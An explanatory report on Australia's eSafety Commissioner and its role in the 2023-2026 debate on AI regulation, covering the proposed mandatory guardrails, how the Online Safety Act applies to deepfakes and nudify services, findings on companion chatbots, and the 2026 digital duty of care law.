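# Julie Inman Grant and eSafety in Australia's debate on AI regulation

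## What was Australia consulting on, and what part did eSafety play?

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's independent regulator for online safety. The title refers to both the commissioner and their office, which is usually called eSafety. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the office takes complaints about abusive and illegal material, enforces codes for the online industry, runs education programmes and oversees the minimum age for social media accounts.

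Julie Inman Grant has been eSafety Commissioner since 2017. She had spent the previous 22 years in the technology industry, and her office now has a budget of close to $50 million, according to an interview with her in Women's Agenda (*‘Outragement’*, 2026). In 2022, Paul Fletcher, then communications minister, announced her reappointment for a further five years (*eSafety Commissioner reappointed*). The Australian Government's directory entry, *eSafety Commissioner*, gives 15 January 2027 as the end of that term. This is consistent with McConvey's description of her as "outgoing" in October 2026 (*Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*).

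In 2023 and again in 2024, the federal government asked the public how it should regulate AI, and eSafety took part both times. Its position changed little. It argued that existing law, including the Online Safety Act, already covers much of the harm people do online with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. It also argued that some gaps need new rules, especially rules that bind companies before they release a product, and that the regulators who already know each field should apply those rules, rather than a new AI-only regulator.

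### From an open question to a proposal

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran both consultations, under the title "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". The department began in June 2023 with a discussion paper on how government should respond to the risks of AI. DP-REG, a forum of four regulators including eSafety, said at the time that the department was starting by asking how far existing laws gave people adequate protection.

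Many respondents thought existing laws did not go far enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the resulting proposals paper, lists the problems they raised. Many laws are based on the assumption that a human acts and decides, so it is unclear how to divide responsibility between the company that builds an AI system and the company that uses it. People harmed by a system may not be able to find out enough about it to prove their case. Regulators can see little of how developers train their models. Some legal rights come with no remedy, or only an indirect one. The department reported an "overwhelming view" that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough where the stakes were high.

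The government set out its direction in an interim response in January 2024. It concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm, and that any new duties should depend on risk, so that AI for parcel delivery, weather monitoring or traffic management could develop largely undisturbed. It also promised four immediate actions. One was to set up a temporary group of experts to advise on "mandatory guardrails", its name for binding duties on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. Another was to consult on the guardrails themselves, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted when it opened the next round.

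That round began in September 2024 with the proposals paper. By then the department had concluded that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and its sixteen questions were mostly about what to add. It asked how the law should define high-risk AI, whether to ban some uses outright, whether the ten proposed guardrails were the right ones and applied to the right companies, and what kind of legislation should contain them. The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time, so that organisations could start on similar practices while it decided.

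### What the department proposed in 2024

The guardrails would apply to developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and to deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. A company can be both. Ordinary users would have no duties under the guardrails, though existing law would still apply to them.

To decide whether a use of AI is high-risk, an organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

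- a person's human rights (principle a)
- a person's physical or mental health or safety (principle b)
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or other effects of similar weight (principle c)
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups (principle d)
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law (principle e)

Principle (f) covers how severe and widespread those harms would be, so it affects how much weight the other five carry. The department gave some borderline examples from the workplace. Software that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records probably would not. The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses. The department asked whether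 Australia should have a list too, but worried that it would also cover harmless uses.

The department treated general-purpose AI separately because principles tied to a particular use are hard to apply to a model with many uses. It defined general-purpose AI as a model that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. It proposed applying the guardrails to all such models, reasoning that nobody can foresee every risk they carry. It also asked whether a narrower test would be better, such as advice from a scientific panel or a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computing.

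The ten guardrails would require organisations to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process that says who is responsible for what
2. run a risk management process
3. secure their systems and govern their data, including where it came from
4. test models before release and monitor systems afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and step in
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI generated the content in front of them
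7. give those affected a way to complain or to challenge a result
8. share information about data, models and risks with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that they have met the other duties, before a system goes on the market

Several of these bear directly on eSafety's field. Under the third, training data could not contain child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who had not consented. The sixth would include a duty to use "best efforts" to make AI-generated images, audio and video detectable as such. This is a fairly soft duty, since the department accepted that even the best labelling and watermarking methods have technical drawbacks. All ten are what lawyers call ex ante regulation, meaning that the duties apply before anyone is hurt, whereas much of existing Australian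 law provides a remedy afterwards.

The department then set out three ways to write the guardrails into law. The options differ mainly in who would enforce the duties and whether the duties could apply to the companies that build the models.

Under option 1, the domain specific approach, there would be no central AI law. Each agency would review the laws it looks after and add any missing guardrails, which existing regulators would enforce with the powers they already had. Duties that apply before release could be imposed only in fields whose laws already allow for them, such as therapeutic goods. The department compared this to the approach of Britain's Sunak government, which had given existing regulators five general principles to interpret in their own fields.

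Under option 2, the framework approach, Parliament would pass one law containing common definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails. A guardrail would become binding and enforceable only once another law referred to it, and that law's regulator would then enforce it using the penalties it already had. Australia has a model for this in the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers that other Acts can draw on. The department saw a weakness in this approach because the guardrails could go no further than the laws that referred to them, and so might miss developers.

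Option 3 was an AI Act that would bind developers and deployers directly across the whole economy. An independent AI regulator would enforce it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department had in mind Canada's draft AI law, which excludes fields that other laws already regulate adequately. The department expected an AI Act to give the most consistent rules and enforcement, but also to cause duplication and coordination problems unless Parliament drafted it carefully, and noted that finding or creating a regulator would take time and money.

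### Who wrote what

eSafety made its views known in three documents, and only one of them is the office's alone.

The earliest is a joint submission of July 2023 from the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). Four regulators formed the forum in March 2022 to share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms: eSafety, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (which handles privacy), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications). Inman Grant signed the submission with Gina Cass-Gottlieb for the competition regulator, Nerida O'Loughlin for the communications regulator and Angelene Falk for the privacy regulator.

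The four regulators agreed with the department that government should start with existing law. Where that law fell short, they wrote, government should look at strengthening it before considering "a separate regime specific to this technology". Most of the rest of the submission is organised by field. In consumer law, DP-REG pointed out that no specific law required anyone to identify and block scams on digital platforms. In competition law, it noted that pricing algorithms which separately learn to keep prices high are probably legal. The fullest case against technology-specific rules, that they are rigid and can leave gaps of their own, is in the part on privacy and concerns the Privacy Act. Inman Grant signed the whole submission, but the part on online safety is the best guide to her own office's thinking. It covers synthetic images of child abuse, sexual deepfakes (fake images or videos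 of real people) and the mass production of messages to bully or groom a target. It describes the powers eSafety already had against these harms and suggests that government consider oversight that starts before a product's release.

eSafety does not seem to have sent the department anything of its own that year. The office's public list, eSafety's *Submissions*, shows only the joint document for the 2023 discussion paper. The office updates the list periodically, so the absence is not quite proof. But the same list does include two other filings on AI from 2023, one to a House of Representatives committee on generative AI in education and one to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. The privacy regulator, by contrast, sent in a submission of its own alongside the joint one. For the 2023 round, then, anyone who wants eSafety's view has to take it from a text that four regulators agreed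 on.

In 2024, DP-REG made a second joint submission, which eSafety co-authored. eSafety filed its own in October, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, which also summarises the joint one. The four DP-REG regulators wanted a coordinated approach across government that still let each of them act within its own framework. They supported option 2 "in principle" and said its success would depend on how government carried it out. In particular, they said expert regulators should still be able to enforce the guardrails using their knowledge of their own fields.

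In its own submission, eSafety took the same position and explained its reasons at more length. It broadly supported the principles for high-risk AI, though it wanted psychological and emotional safety to count alongside physical and mental health. It supported mandatory guardrails, and preferred the framework law to an AI Act, which it thought presented "practical challenges". The submission is in eSafety's name throughout, so it is not a personal statement by Inman Grant.

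Much of it describes what eSafety already does, which the office said was its main purpose. eSafety had a reason to care which laws would cover AI, because an independent review of the Online Safety Act was under way at the same time, with a report due on 31 October 2024 and generative AI among its terms of reference. eSafety asked the government not to regulate AI separately in a way that would split up a regulator's remit.

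The office also contributed to the government's own work on AI policy, and the proposals paper contains a case study of eSafety's codes and standards. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described how eSafety had sent back a draft code for search engines so that it would cover generative AI, and had written a standard with duties for certain generative AI services. According to a footnote, the explicit preventative duties proposed in Australia up to then had come from the eSafety Commissioner, under the existing Act. The department thought the current system unfit for AI, while eSafety was telling it to build on existing law, but the department still used eSafety's work as one of its main examples of a regulator already acting on AI.

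## How does the Online Safety Act already reach harms from generative AI?

eSafety's argument starts with the way the Act defines harmful material. The definitions turn on what the material shows, whom it targets and how badly it is likely to affect them. They do not depend on how somebody made it, so if a fake image meets a definition, eSafety can treat it as it would treat a photograph. A law of this kind is called technology-neutral. In its 2024 submission, eSafety traced the idea to 2018, when the first statutory review of its governing legislation pointed to the need for rules that are neutral about technology, platform and device.

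In 2024, Inman Grant told a Senate inquiry into a bill on sexual deepfakes that "each of our complaints schemes covers synthetically generated material". In the same speech, eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*, she credited work her office had done on deepfakes in 2020.

The Act lets eSafety deal with such material by acting on complaints about a particular image, video or message, and by enforcing rules about how online companies run their systems.

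### The four complaints schemes

Each scheme has its own definition, and synthetic material has to meet it just as real material does.

- Image-based abuse means posting an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to post one. The Act says it makes no difference whether somebody has altered the image. A child cannot give consent. Making a fake image and keeping it private is outside this prohibition.
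- Cyberbullying of a child means material that is probably intended to affect a particular Australian child, and is likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate them.
- Adult cyber abuse has a higher bar. The material must target a particular Australian adult, the poster must probably have intended serious harm to that person's body or mental health, and a reasonable person in the target's position must find it menacing, harassing or offensive.
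- Class 1 and class 2 material follow the national classification system for films and games. Class 1 is material that the Classification Board has refused to classify, or probably would, such as child sexual abuse material. Class 2 is material rated R18+ or X18+, such as pornography.

eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), part of a set of briefing papers for Senate hearings in February 2026, reports 3,073 complaints of adult cyber abuse for the financial year to date, of which 2% met the legal threshold. For child cyberbullying, the figure was 18%. Because the Act is technology-neutral, it applies the same thresholds to deepfakes as to other material, so eSafety usually cannot order a deepfake's removal when an adult complains of abuse.

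Intimate images are easier to act on, because the victim does not have to prove serious harm. Of the 3,843 reports of image-based abuse in the period the briefing covers, only 55 involved digitally altered images, up from 25 a year earlier. More than half of the 3,843 reports concerned threats to share an image, so there was nothing yet to take down.

### A worked example

Suppose a student uses a nudify service to turn a photo of a 15-year-old classmate into a fake nude, then posts it on social media. Three of the four schemes apply, all except the adult scheme. The post is image-based abuse because it shows an intimate image without valid consent. It is very likely to be cyberbullying because it would seriously humiliate a particular child. It is also likely to be class 1 material because it sexualises someone under 18.

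eSafety can order the student who posted the image to remove it. Under the cyberbullying scheme it can also order them to stop posting such material about the child, and to apologise. For image-based abuse, it can ask a court for a civil penalty. By the time of her Senate statement, Inman Grant's office had already used the image-based abuse scheme to take a man to the Federal Court over deepfakes.

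The platform has to remove the image within 24 hours of receiving a formal notice, but how soon eSafety can send that notice depends on the scheme. Under the cyberbullying scheme as it stood until late 2026, someone first had to complain to the platform and then wait 48 hours. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) cut the wait to 24 hours and let eSafety skip this step if complaining to the platform could cause further harm. For class 1 material, eSafety can make its own assessment or ask the Classification Board, which takes up to five business days for a priority application and up to 20 for a standard one. eSafety has relied more on the Board since a legal challenge by X Corp, the company behind the social network X. The image-based abuse scheme has no waiting period, so it is the obvious one to use here.

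eSafety usually begins by asking platforms to remove material. It sent them 567 informal notifications about intimate images in the same reporting period, and 75% led to removal, although the platforms had no legal duty to comply. Most of the unsuccessful notifications involved pornography sites that had no contact point and concealed who hosted them.

These measures do little about the nudify service. A removal notice applies to an image where people can see it, and the service that made this one may not be displaying it to anyone. If the student had made the picture and never shared it, the image-based abuse scheme would not apply. To act against the service itself, eSafety has to use the rules on companies' systems.

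### Rules for companies' systems

Under the Act, industry associations draft codes for eight sections of the online industry, and eSafety can write a standard where a draft falls short. Codes and standards are both enforceable. The Act treats AI-generated class 1 and class 2 material the same as other material in those classes, but eSafety wrote in its 2024 submission that the risks of AI-generated material had "necessitated specific requirements" in some codes and standards. Its two main examples were the search engine code and the standard for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most websites and apps.

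eSafety registered the search code, redrafted to cover generative AI, in September 2023, and it took effect on 12 March 2024. Search companies must take steps to keep class 1 material out of the results that their built-in AI tools return. They must also make synthetic versions of such material harder to find, and make clear to users when they are dealing with AI.

The standard came into force in December 2024, with a grace period on enforcement until June 2025. It applies to "high impact generative AI" services, meaning those with more than an immaterial risk of producing X18+ or refused classification material. These services must stop people from using them to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material, regularly test their models, and fix any problems the tests find. As Inman Grant told the Senate committee, the standards also cover the online libraries that distribute AI models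 and apps. One such library, Hugging Face, later changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to minimise these risks.

The Basic Online Safety Expectations are softer, because a company that ignores one faces no penalty. On 30 May 2024 the communications minister amended them to mention generative AI by name. Companies whose services include it are expected to build safety into its design and maintenance, and to act in advance to limit unlawful or harmful uses. eSafety can issue a transparency notice requiring a company to report on what it is doing to meet the Expectations, and a company that fails to answer can face a penalty of up to $825,000.

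eSafety used these rules to argue that it already had mandatory guardrails of its own. Its submission matched them to the ten guardrails the department had proposed:

| Existing rule | Proposed guardrail |
|---|---|
| Search code: limits on AI results, and telling users about AI | 1 (accountability), 2 (risk management), 4 (testing and monitoring), 6 (informing users) |
| Search code: reports to eSafety on compliance | 9 (records) |
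| Standard: testing and adjusting AI models | 4 (testing and monitoring) |
| Expectations: safety in the design of generative AI | 1, 2 and 4, "among others" |
| Expectations: limiting unlawful and harmful uses | 2 and 3 (security and data governance), "among others" |
| Transparency notices | 8 (transparency) |

The match is closest for testing and risk management. It is looser for guardrail 8, which would have companies share information with others in the AI supply chain, whereas a transparency notice gives information to the regulator and, through published reports, to the public. eSafety named no equivalent for guardrail 5 on human oversight, guardrail 7 on challenging a result, or guardrail 10 on formal checks before a system goes on the market. The existing rules also cover fewer harms, since the standard's testing duty is meant to prevent child abuse and terrorist material and does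 not deal with, for example, a biased hiring tool. The table therefore supports eSafety's claim that a new law could duplicate some of its work, but it does not show that the guardrails already existed.

### How eSafety has used these powers

eSafety had issued 27 transparency notices by October 2024 and 31 by February 2026. Twenty-three of the 31 were one-off notices, and the other eight require a report every six months for two years. Companies have not always cooperated. Telegram answered one notice 160 days late and did not pay the $957,780 fine that eSafety issued in response. X Corp challenged a notice about the chatbot Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material, and a tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

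eSafety has had its strongest results against nudify services. In September 2025, it formally warned a British company whose services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reported that the company had advertised features for "undressing any girl" and an option to generate images of schoolgirls. According to eSafety's register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, the company had broken the standard's requirement to disrupt and deter child sexual exploitation material. The company withdrew three services from Australia.

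Since 9 March 2026, a further set of codes, on age-restricted material, has required AI services that let people generate sexually explicit material to check that users are adults. In May, eSafety gave a nudify service with 50,000 Australian visits a month 14 days to introduce age checks. That service and two related ones withdrew instead, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. Another company promised to comply after receiving a direction in June. By October 2026, eight of the most widely used services had left Australia or added age limits and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

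This enforcement might have stopped the student in the worked example from making the image. But the 2026 directions were about age checks, which Inman Grant said were "by no means a silver bullet". The three services that left in 2025 later came back under new owners, with age checks in place, and the age-restricted codes do not stop an adult from using such a service on a photo of another adult.

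The same limit applied to Grok in January 2026. After reports that people were using it to create child sexual exploitation material, eSafety opened an investigation into its maker, xAI, under the standard. For images of adults, eSafety acknowledged in a briefing that it could seek the removal of particular images but could not use the codes and standards against image-based abuse as a systemic problem. It received only three complaints about image-based abuse in the first days of January, and none of the Grok material it had assessed from 18 other complaints met the class 1 threshold.

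Parliament has since added a power aimed at the tools themselves. The Digital Duty of Care law it passed in November 2026 lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports. The September draft would have directed such notices to app stores and search engines and given them 24 hours to comply. The draft defined the tools by what people use them to make, so even this new power follows the Act's usual approach.

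### Companion chatbots

The codes that began in March 2026 also cover companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, Inman Grant explained that a companion service must either prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate content or check users' ages. It must also provide crisis and mental health information.

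eSafety had sent transparency notices to four such services in October 2025: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It published its findings the following March. None of the four had meaningful age checks, and they relied mainly on users stating their own age when they signed up. Most did not refer users to support services when a conversation turned to suicide or self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderation staff, and did not adequately test their systems for misuse. eSafety estimated that about 200,000 Australian children had used an AI companion.

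These findings describe the services before the new codes applied to them, so they are better evidence of the need for the codes than of how well they work. Some of the companies improved their age checks after receiving the notices, and Inman Grant praised Character.AI for the steps it had taken. Chub AI had already left Australia on 1 October 2025, after eSafety contacted it about the Expectations, which seem to have had some effect in this case even though they carry no penalty.

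### Does covering a harm prevent it?

The Act's technology-neutral definitions determine which material eSafety may act against, but not what the company that built the model should have done beforehand. A useful rule on that has to deal with how the technology works, since a duty to test a model and adjust it would mean little to a web forum. This is why the Act still needed a search code redrafted for AI, a standard for generative AI and an amendment to the Expectations, which might otherwise seem to contradict eSafety's argument that it is technology-neutral.

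The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made a broader version of the objection in *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), its June submission to the independent review of the Act. It wrote that existing laws probably "do not sufficiently prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It argued that many laws mainly offer redress, which is of limited use when AI can do harm quickly and at scale before a regulator acts. People may also never seek redress because they may not know they are dealing with an AI system. The department was discussing Australian law as a whole, and its example of a law focused on redress was consumer law, but it also listed deepfake pornography and AI-generated cyber abuse among the risks that concerned it.

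The objection is strong against the complaints schemes, which work only once the material exists and someone has reported it. Inman Grant's evidence to the Senate committee supports it. The law treats synthetic and real images alike, but the tools for finding them work less well on newly generated ones. Platforms find known child abuse images by matching them against a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes. An image enters the database only after someone has reported it, so a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Offenders can produce such images faster than investigators can process them, she said, and this was already straining a system that hotlines and police had spent two decades building. She also cited figures from the main American clearing house for such reports, which showed that only five AI companies had reported AI-generated abuse material to it, out of an estimated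 15,000 in the United States in 2023.

The objection is weaker against the codes and standards, which do impose duties before anyone is hurt. Four months after the department's submission, eSafety in effect replied by describing the codes and standards as "existing mandatory guardrails" with thresholds "carefully calibrated" to high-risk uses. On this view, the neutral Act keeps new kinds of fake images from falling outside the law merely because they are new, and eSafety and industry can write detailed AI-specific rules without waiting for Parliament to pass another Act.

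That reply is persuasive about the law's design, but the detailed rules took a long time to arrive. Inman Grant described nudify apps to senators in 2024. The standard covering them took effect that December, and eSafety issued its first warning under it nine months later. The age-restricted codes took about 14 months to draft and register, and most of their AI duties began six months after that. In the meantime, the Act covered the images, but the companies producing them had few enforceable duties to prevent them.

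In the same Senate statement, Inman Grant said Australia could not "simply regulate our way out of these harms", and that developers of both proprietary and open-source AI had to consider safety at every stage of their work. She also said she would look to the government and the review of the Act for tools, beyond the existing powers, to prevent people from creating and hosting apps whose sole purpose is abuse.

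## Where did eSafety say further rules were needed?

eSafety did not claim that the Online Safety Act was enough. Between July 2023 and November 2026, the office or Inman Grant herself pointed to four gaps. Most of eSafety's powers begin only after a product is on the market. The government's proposed definition of high-risk AI left out some of the harms eSafety deals with. Some fake videos hurt people badly without meeting any threshold in the Act. And eSafety depends heavily on what companies tell it about their own systems. Parliament answered much of the first complaint in November 2026, when it passed a digital duty of care.

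### Safety before release

The complaint about timing is in the joint submission of July 2023, in a passage on Safety by Design. This is an eSafety programme that encourages companies to anticipate harm while they are still designing a product, and gives them free risk assessment tools and guidance. DP-REG wrote that companies should apply it to all AI products from the earliest stages. Drawing on eSafety's consultations with experts, the four regulators suggested what this could involve:

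- using good-quality data, cleaned of illegal and exploitative material
- having policies and processes that stop users from generating harmful content
- using watermarks and detection tools to identify AI-generated material
- checking features for risks to different groups of users
- giving people a clear way to report problems, with rules on which reports are urgent and who handles them
- publishing system and model cards, which are documents that help regulators, researchers and the public understand a model

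Some of these, such as clean training data and the labelling of AI content, reappeared 14 months later in the department's proposed guardrails. In 2023, though, no company had to do any of them. The regulators said that Safety by Design "is not enforceable through eSafety's legislative powers", and that those powers generally apply only once a technology is available to Australians. By then the company has already made many of the decisions that matter for safety.

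They asked only that government consider the need for "ex ante regulatory oversight", so that effective guardrails exist before a technology is released to the public. They did not say whether that meant a regulator testing products, a licence, or a duty on companies to do their own checks.

Inman Grant was blunter later that year, when her office published a position statement on generative AI. She said in eSafety's *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* that "harms will only get worse as the technology becomes more widespread and sophisticated" unless industry built in guardrails from the outset. That month eSafety had received its first reports of students using generative AI to make sexually explicit content and bully other students with it.

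The search engine code and the standard for generative AI services narrowed the gap during 2024, but mainly for class 1 material. For most other harms, eSafety could make companies report on safe design but could only encourage them to adopt it.

### Which harms make an AI system high-risk?

In its October 2024 submission, eSafety broadly supported the department's principles for identifying high-risk AI, but worried that such general principles might miss harms specific to a particular field. It gave examples from online safety. Criminals were using face-swapping software on video calls to trap victims. eSafety said it was "only a matter of time" before chatbots groomed children or extorted money over sexual images at scale. Some models could tailor extremist propaganda to a person by analysing their social media posts.

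Principle (b), on harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety, was the closest to eSafety's work. eSafety thought "physical or mental" was too narrow because it did not cover psychological and emotional safety. Its examples were coercive control, a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another, often a partner, and simulated assault in immersive virtual environments. eSafety wrote that simulated assault can have a "real, traumatic and visceral impact" on the victim when it happens in real time in a private virtual space.

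It is unclear how much the wording would change. Trauma after a virtual assault is surely already a mental health matter. Coercive control is a stronger argument for a change, because a woman whose partner uses AI to impersonate her friends may end up isolated and afraid without having a diagnosable condition. eSafety asked for further discussion of how the principles would apply, but did not propose replacement wording. The adult cyber abuse scheme in eSafety's own Act has a similar limit, since it requires a probable intention to cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

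eSafety's other criticism concerned nudify services. The department's principles seemed to place them under (e), on harm to the economy and society. eSafety wanted them assessed under (a), (b) and (c) as well, as a significant risk to individuals' rights and safety. This could affect the result. A company that considers only society at large can argue that one fake image makes little difference. If it has to consider the person in the image, the harm is severe even when only one person suffers it, and severity is one of the things principle (f) tells the company to weigh.

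### Why can't eSafety remove every harmful deepfake?

eSafety also identified a gap in the Act's coverage of non-sexual deepfakes. In a submission to a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI, quoted by The Queenslander, it wrote that a non-sexual deepfake, such as a face swap, a fake dance video or a harmful meme, can cause deep distress, but that eSafety "may be unable to seek its removal unless it meets the relevant threshold". The inquiry was due to hear from Inman Grant in Sydney on 20 October 2026.

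Suppose a man puts a colleague's face on a video of a stranger who is drunk and falling over at a party. He posts it to a local Facebook group, where her clients see it. She is 35, fully clothed in the video, and mortified. She could try each of the four complaints schemes:

- **Image-based abuse.** The scheme covers fake images, but only intimate ones, and nothing in this video is intimate.
- **Class 1 and class 2 material.** A clip of someone falling over at a party is very unlikely to be refused classification or rated R18+.
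- **Cyberbullying.** This scheme protects children. If she were 15, the same video might well qualify, because it could seriously humiliate her.
- **Adult cyber abuse.** This is her only real chance, but the man must probably have intended serious harm to her, and he says it was a joke. Unless he has also threatened her or kept up a campaign against her, the complaint will probably fail on intention, however bad the effect on her.

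eSafety could still ask Facebook to take the video down, but Facebook could refuse. She might have a claim in defamation, since the video makes her look drunk in public, but she would have to bring it herself.

Another option was the "My Face, My Rights" bill, which Senator David Pocock introduced on 24 November 2025 to amend the Online Safety Act. It would let victims of deepfakes sue for emotional damages, according to Dundas Lawyers' *artificial intelligence law*. That would help the woman in the example without requiring eSafety to decide whether the video is abuse. Lowering the threshold for removal would be simpler for her, but face swaps are also common in political satire, and a regulator that could remove any face swap that upset someone would soon have to rule on satire of ministers.

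In its submission, eSafety also returned to coercive control. It was concerned that abusers could use AI for financial abuse and impersonation, and that their victims might seek support from chatbots instead of experts trained to deal with trauma.

### Who checks what companies say about their systems?

In a November 2026 statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant argued that a company's policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether its safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wanted online safety regulators to have the powers and technical skill to examine digital platforms and AI systems independently.

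The existing transparency notices show why, because companies answer them with their own accounts of what they do. If a chatbot company reports that it tests its model for dangerous replies about self-harm, eSafety learns that the tests exist but not necessarily whether the model passes them.

Parts of this request go back to the earlier consultations. In 2023, the four regulators warned that wider use of AI could make it even harder for them to get access to algorithms, code and other technical material that companies may keep in other countries. In 2024, eSafety asked for "an uplift in technical skills" among existing regulators.

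The digital duty of care bill dealt with some of this. The Senate committee's report on the bill, also from November 2026, lists provisions on investigative powers, access to data for research, and "sock puppet identities", which are invented accounts that pose as ordinary users. These could be very useful for testing chatbots, because an investigator could pose as a 13-year-old and see how a chatbot responds. But legal powers do not provide the technical staff Inman Grant asked for, and investigators who can demand test results still need to know which tests to ask about.

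### The digital duty of care

The independent review of the Online Safety Act recommended a duty of care, a general legal responsibility on online services to prevent harm. This proposal did most to address the 2023 complaint about timing. The review found that Australia's online safety framework, world-leading when it began in 2015, had not kept pace with rapid change online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

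*Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report from late 2025, quotes the review's reasons for a duty of care. The review said that regulating one piece of material at a time reacts to harm, whereas a duty of care is "preventative". It also said that a focus on content misses harm from contact and conduct, and that a general duty can deal with "technologies and harms not yet dreamed of". In making this last point, it listed generative AI among the things that shape people's experience online.

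This extends eSafety's case for technology-neutral law from the definition of harmful material to the responsibilities of companies. The provider of a new kind of AI service would have to consider safety even if no code yet covered that service.

The government announced in 2024 that it would introduce such a duty. It formally responded to the review on 14 April 2026, according to its May design paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). The framework would cover generative AI systems as well as social media, games, search engines, app stores and others, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*. In July, the government included the duty in a package on AI and consumer safety. Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities* reported that the communications department would lead work on legislation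 requiring AI companies to incorporate safety by design. eSafety had promoted safety by design for years as a voluntary practice.

The Australian Government took comments on a draft for two weeks in September and introduced the bill in October. In the lower house, the independent MP Kate Chaney won government support for an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage users to depend on them instead of human relationships. Services would have to protect children from this behaviour, but children could still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment is close to what eSafety meant by emotional safety in 2024. It also goes further than the codes of March 2026, whose rules on companion chatbots mainly address sexual and other age-inappropriate content.

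Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026 after the government made a deal with the Greens. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from about A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that the law also aims to let people sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

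AI chatbots are among the services the law covers. Low-risk small businesses are exempt, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's website as an example. The basic duty is to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, in the words of Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, sets out more specific requirements. Platforms must:

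- find and reduce risks from harmful content
- write a risk assessment every year
- identify major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling
- give users under 18 stronger protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders
- let users opt out of feeds chosen by an algorithm

Users will also have to prove their age to see pornography.

Unlike in 2023, a chatbot company now has to look for foreseeable dangers in its own product, even if no one has complained. But an annual risk assessment written by the company is weaker than oversight before a product's public release, an idea the four regulators had raised. The department's tenth guardrail, a formal check before a high-risk system goes on the market, would have been closer to that idea.

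The duty may also remove some of the detailed rules eSafety already has. Under the September draft, the new regime would replace the existing industry codes and standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to *Digital duty of care* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mallesons. eSafety presented those rules in 2024 as its existing guardrails for AI. A general duty covers more harms than the generative AI standard does, but the standard explicitly requires a company to test its model and fix the problems it finds. If nothing equally specific replaces it, eSafety could have a broader law that is harder to enforce.

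### The dispute over the duty

Critics of the bill objected first to its vagueness. In *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued that overly broad definitions would make it hard for companies to comply. The two, who write for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, also said the bill's enforcement powers threatened encryption and warned that a right to sue would lead to frivolous cases. The American ambassador, David Brat, complained of "vaguely defined 'harms'" and a disproportionate burden on American companies.

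The review had in effect already answered this, since a duty meant to cover unforeseen harms cannot list them. That is a good reason for a broad duty, but it leaves companies unsure what counts as enough. Changes made during the bill's passage also gave them more to lose by guessing wrong, with a penalty of up to 5% of global revenue and the prospect of private lawsuits.

Brat said that unclear rules with such large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already told Parliament in October that the law would not undermine free speech, because Australians would decide what they see, instead of someone in the United States. His argument fairly describes the option to turn off an algorithm, but does not address what a platform might delete. Wells said the law was "not about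 disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion", but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred of women, violence and intimidation. The bill also had a category of excluded material, and the Senate committee considered how it should treat public health, public interest and religious material.

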